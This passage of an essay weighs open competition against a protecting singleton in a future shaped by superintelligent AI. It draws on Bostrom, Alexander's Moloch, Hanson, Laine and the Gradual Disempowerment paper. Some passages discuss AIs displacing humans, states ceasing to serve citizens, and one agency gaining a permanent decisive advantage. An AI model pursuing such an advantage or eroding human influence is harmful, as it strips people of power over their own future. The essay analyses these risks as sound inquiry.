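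The two lineages are real rivals for the same space, and the loss is permanent, but it ends the chess. This can happen without anyone attacking the players or beating them at anything. Open competition can therefore preserve real rivals and real stakes while eliminating most of the contests that people enjoy.

The example assumes that games slow growth and that the gap stays the same for a thousand years. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* gives reasons to doubt the first assumption. Schwitzgebel points out that evolution often rewards cooperation. Partner preferences might favour great artistic taste or benevolence, and competition between groups might favour loyalty and companionship. If good chess players attracted more allies, the players' lineage would grow faster.

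Competition might also affect whether superintelligences would be conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that a superintelligence might not be, because it would find everything so easy that it never needed the effortful thinking that people do consciously. Schwitzgebel replies that its rivals would keep things from being easy. So competition might preserve consciousness, if hard problems require it, or eliminate it, as Bostrom fears, if unconscious programs can solve the same problems with fewer resources. Nobody knows which is right, and if the competitors felt nothing, they might not be real rivals.

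A singleton could protect the players by changing what helps a lineage to grow, which Bostrom calls reshaping the fitness function. Taking just under 1% of the faster lineage's resources each year would be enough to slow its growth to 2%. But the singleton would have to collect this levy everywhere and indefinitely. If a group one-millionth the size of the rest escaped the levy and kept growing at 3%, it would catch up with them in about 1,400 years. To prevent the instability Schwitzgebel expects, a protector would therefore need a great deal of power.

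### A thousand fish farms

People can also fall into this kind of trap when they can all see it. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) uses the name of an ancient god, taken from an Allen Ginsberg poem, for systems that everyone hates and nobody designed. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1, so if they all pollute, they earn nothing. If they all use filters, which cost $300 a month each, every farm earns $700.

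But whatever the others do, any farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, while the other 999 farms lose $1 each. Once 400 farmers have done this, each of them earns $600, less than when everyone used a filter, and those who still use filters earn $300. A voluntary pact fails because each farmer does best by breaking it while everyone else keeps it.

Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* quotes the general rule Alexander draws from his examples. When competitors get a chance to do better by sacrificing something else they value, those who take it prosper and the rest die out. Eventually they are all equally competitive again, but what they sacrificed is gone. Bostrom's two billionaires did this on a small scale when they lengthened their yachts and ended up with the same ranks.

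The farmers need someone to make them use filters. They would still be rivals, because they could go on competing over the price and quality of their fish. Such a rule removes one way of winning without ending the contest, as FIDE's ban on chess engines in the playing hall does.

Alexander wants a far more powerful referee. He thinks competition will wear away all human values unless people build a superintelligent AI to tend the universe like a gardener. But an ordinary government can regulate a lake, so the argument for a gardener has to rest on cases where the competitors are governments, or AIs that no government can control.

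Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that making them 95% selfish would change the result. It wouldn't in the fish example, at least if 95% selfish means that a farmer values another farmer's dollar 5% as much as his own. Turning off his filter costs the others $999, which would matter to him as much as losing about $50 himself, and he gains $299. He would keep the filter on only if he valued their money at least about 30% as much as his own. People who know their neighbours may well care that much, but competing companies or AIs might not.

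Another of Alexander's examples supports his opponents as much as it supports him. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. A benevolent ruler could end this at once, but so might a neighbouring country that invaded, took in refugees or showed people that they could live differently. If the rules covered the whole world, there would be no neighbour to do this. The system might then even count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, which includes a single moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else.

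### Competition as a cure for rot

The economist Robin Hanson favours open competition. In Overcoming Bias' *Earth a Status Report*, a reply to Alexander, he writes that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust remedy for systems that decay or destroy themselves. A global government could also decay, with no competitor to replace it. It might also stop civilisation from spreading to distant places because they would be hard to control.

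Hanson credits competition with everything that has gone right among living things. It has governed life on Earth for four billion years and creatures with brains for at least half a billion. He believes that the lives of those creatures, and of the hundred billion or so humans so far, were on average worth living. So competition has not destroyed everything of value, though it has had plenty of time to do so.

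This is good evidence against the claim that competition always ends badly, but weaker evidence about minds that can redesign themselves, because for most of those four billion years no creature could remove its own love of play to save energy. Hanson himself calls the present a brief "dreamtime" in which people are unusually rich, and he expects further competition to make our descendants value reproduction directly and abstractly.

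He can accept this because he doesn't insist that his descendants share his values. He imagines future people so used to text that they lose interest in sound. Music becomes a niche taste while other arts flourish, and he wouldn't consider that terrible. Chess could also become a niche taste without much loss if people invented other games. But descendants who wanted only to reproduce might regard all games as a waste of resources. They would still have real rivals and a great deal to lose. Anyone who thinks real rivalry is good in itself has to say whether that future is a good one and, if it isn't, what else they value in a chess match.

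Some readers told Hanson that he had misunderstood Alexander, who was only complaining about situations where individually rational choices leave everyone worse off. Hanson answered that this complaint is just a well-expressed mood and doesn't remotely support handing the world to an AI. He proposes testing solutions on a small scale and letting the successes persuade others to copy them. That could work for the lake, because a filter law can be tried on one lake first. It works less well for a race to build weapons or claim new territory, where people who hold back for a trial may lose. Bostrom cites an earlier model of Hanson's in which competing colonists, with no singleton to restrain them, burn up the resources of space in their hurry to claim them.

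### Whether people would be in the contest

Competition between superintelligences might be difficult and important, with real rivals, and still involve no humans. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, asks what people could still compete for once AI did their work better and more cheaply. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

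Laine argues that talent is currently hard to buy because talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about a mission than a salary. This gives outsiders a chance against richer rivals. The Wright brothers, who paid for their work with income from their bicycle shop, flew before Samuel Langley's well-funded project did. In a future run by AI, however, anyone with enough computing power could copy the best AI researcher, and the copies would work on whatever their owner wanted. An investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without finding a single human founder.

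Laine expects the same change to close most other routes by which people without money or power have changed the world. He thinks human achievement in the hard sciences will probably end within a few years. Politics may be the least affected, because most people want human politicians and politicians make the rules. He concludes that those who own a lot of capital when AI replaces human labour will keep their advantage permanently.

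In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine also used the rocket company SpaceX as an example of a poorer company that beat a richer rival, Blue Origin. One reader replied that SpaceX had never had less money. Another objected that Google had almost every advantage in the race to build AGI and was still behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The Google example is a fair point about companies run by people, but Laine's claim concerns a time when anyone with money could buy the same talent.

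*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander's response on Astral Codex Ten, explains how wealth rankings could freeze. If everyone has an equally good AI to invest for them, everyone earns the same return. Suppose Vera has $10 million and Wes has $1 million. If both fortunes grow by 10% a year, she will always be ten times as rich. One of Laine's readers suggested that more patient people would slowly gain ground. If Vera spends 2% of her wealth each year and Wes spends nothing, hers grows by only 8%, and he catches up in about 125 years. So the rankings can change, but Wes catches up by saving, without any real contest between them.

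In Laine's best case, the future resembles a much richer Norway, funded by AI instead of oil. Everyone lives well, but people can realistically pursue their ambitions only through social and political games within their own circle. They still have real rivals, because someone can lose a local election or a friend's respect for good. Laine objects that nobody could rise far from where they started or change much outside their own circle. He and Yudkowsky both want people's contests to matter to the wider world.

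Even that quiet life lasts only as long as somebody pays for it. Laine argues that states have treated their citizens better since the industrial revolution partly because they needed educated workers and prosperous customers to compete with other states. Workers could also strike, and soldiers could refuse to fight. If AI ran the economy and the army, a state would have less reason to listen to its people, and spending on them would leave less money for competing with other states. A state that looked after its citizens could then fall behind a less scrupulous neighbour, just as the players' lineage fell behind the one that only worked.

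*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to culture as well as to economies and states. All three have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. As AI takes over people's roles, people could gradually lose their influence without any AI seizing power. The losses would reinforce each other. For example, a government that got most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters who wanted to restrain those companies.

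Owning the machines might not be enough to prevent this. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment (2024)* accepts that people could live well as a class of owners, contributing little and collecting most of what AI produced, but doesn't expect this to happen by default in a competitive AI economy.

All of these arguments depend on AI replacing human labour almost completely, and nobody knows how quickly power would shift after that. Another of Laine's readers noted that Roman emperors, medieval lords and industrialists all thought their power was permanent until new technology ended it. But that technology helped human challengers because they could use it better than the people in power. If these arguments are right, the real rivals in a multipolar future would mostly be AIs, and people would need protection just to keep playing against each other.

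### Protectors that leave room for rivals

A protector doesn't have to decide how people live. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that contains the experience machine, Nozick also proposed a framework in which people could try out different utopias. He begins by imagining that anyone can create a world and fill it with other people, who are also free to leave and create their own. Suppose Maya creates a world of climbers who lose to her in three races out of four. They will leave for worlds where they can win more often unless they think her company or the climbing is worth the losses. Orrin, too, could have chosen whether to stay.

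In the real world, this becomes a set of communities that compete for members, who are free to join and leave. Each community can be as strict as it likes internally. A minimal state protects people from force, theft and fraud, and otherwise leaves the communities alone. Survey & Range, a blog that traces versions of this idea through several writers, notes that it depends on consent and a right to leave, which complicate it greatly.

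Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex Abridged, 2014) addresses some of the complications by imagining a wizard who discovers a chain of islands and gives a ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends to found a colony. The colonies set up a united government, UniGov, and pay for its army. UniGov stops them from invading or polluting each other, and from broadcasting to people who don't want it. Anyone who wants to leave a community gets a free flight out, and if the community tries to stop them, UniGov burns its city. Every child also has to take a class in which a UniGov teacher describes the other communities and explains how to leave.

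A community in the Archipelago can suffer a real and lasting loss without a war. If a community of 100,000 loses 2% of its members to other communities every year, about 13,000 will remain after a century. Nobody arranged that loss, and the rival communities really wanted those members.

But Alexander's plan also removes many contests, because it settles disagreements by moving the opponents apart. He sees this as its main attraction, since arguments about how everyone should live never end. Parents and missionaries might disagree, because Christians and atheists on separate islands still compete for the next generation, and UniGov has already decided what the children will hear in class. A community that thinks the class is biased has to persuade UniGov to change it, since attracting more settlers won't help. UniGov commands an army that every other community helps to pay for.

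UniGov would also have to deal with population growth. As long as there are empty islands, communities that have many children can send them to new colonies. When the islands are full, a community that grows by 3% a year will crowd out one that grows by 2%, unless UniGov limits the faster-growing community's numbers or reserves land for the slower one. UniGov would then be controlling territory as well as keeping the peace, which makes it look much more like one of Bostrom's singletons and much less like a night watchman.

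In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues propose that many overlapping bodies share the governance of each AI system, with no one at the top. They reject the assumption that people who reasoned well enough would end up with the same values, and they want AI systems to help people live together while still disagreeing. Each system would follow the standards of the community it serves and adapt as those standards change.

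| | Nozick's framework | The Archipelago | Leibo and colleagues' quilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a community can win or lose | Members, and its own survival | Members, and its own survival | Influence over shared standards |
| What the rules forbid | Force, theft, fraud, and keeping people against their will | War, pollution, unwanted broadcasts, and keeping people against their will | It varies from one community to another |
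| Who enforces them | A minimal state | UniGov and its army | Many overlapping bodies |
| How people can challenge the enforcer | By persuasion | By persuasion | By turning to another body |

The quilt does best on the last row because it has no supreme enforcer, but that also means nobody may be strong enough to stop a member that builds an army or multiplies as fast as it can. If the other members reliably united against every such threat, they might form a singleton themselves, since Bostrom's definition covers any arrangement that can solve coordination problems for the whole world. This singleton could be much looser than UniGov, and people inside it could still argue about almost everything.

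### Stakes that need permission

A protector strong enough to enforce its rules can also change them. Citizens of the Archipelago keep their islands, and climbers in a zone without rescue face danger, only as long as the protector allows it. Someone could object that their stakes aren't fully real, because everything they win or lose depends on a decision the protector could reverse.

Chess players also compete under rules that FIDE can change, so permission alone isn't the problem. But players who lose confidence in FIDE can found another federation, and FIDE can't give back the years someone has lost. A protector that can reverse any loss has to keep choosing not to. If it promises not to and keeps that promise for a thousand years, the losers really have lost, and a baker whose shop has closed won't feel that her loss was less real because the protector could have saved it. But any assurance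 she has depends on the protector's word.

The dependence matters more if the protector turns out to be bad. Bostrom points out that in a world of many states, other states may overtake or invade one that ruins itself. Its people may emigrate, technology may reach it from abroad, and better-run societies may inspire reform. None of this would help in a bad singleton, because "all the eggs are in one basket". He suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies inside it. Those societies would still need its permission to exist, so they would offer little protection if it changed its mind.

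People could try to keep the protector open to challenge. Williams's Prime Intellect could be challenged, which let Caroline and Lawrence end everyone else's world along with their own. A protector that is easy to overthrow can't offer much protection, and whoever overthrows it may be worse.

Elections might be a better way to do it. Bostrom allows that a singleton's inhabitants or their representatives could decide its goals, and parties could then compete for control of it without being able to destroy it. They would be real rivals for something very valuable, as politicians are now. Even Fukuyama's people who want to be superior to others could run for an office, one that Banks's Minds, though tolerant, never put up for election. But the winner would control the surveillance and security technology that Bostrom thinks could keep a singleton stable for ever, and might stay in power permanently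 by using it against the opposition.

### When one competitor wins

Open competition is not guaranteed to last either. If no authority can stop one competitor from defeating all the others, one may eventually do it. Bostrom thinks a breakthrough in AI or in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, could put a single agency so far ahead that it could prevent the rest from catching up. The winner would then be a singleton that had made no promises to anyone. Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand, by agreement, could have shared the benefits more fairly.

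Competition at the top has to survive every such danger, because one permanent winner would end it. Suppose the chance of a permanent winner emerging is 5% in each century. The powers then have about a 60% chance of still competing after 1,000 years, and a 0.6% chance after 10,000. The 5% is only an illustration, but a lower figure would mostly delay the result unless the risk keeps falling.

Bostrom mentions that cryptography could make it harder to build a singleton that relies on central control, and Hanson's worry that rulers would forbid expansion suggests that distance could have the same effect. Bostrom nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points partly to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. But every one of those groups still had outsiders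 to deal with, so the trend doesn't show that a group with no outsiders is possible. Even if a singleton formed, it could decay from within, as Hanson expects, unless its technology prevented that.

If some competitors headed into space fast enough, the others might be unable to catch them. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. That distance would protect them from conquest by one another, but it would also leave each without a rival.
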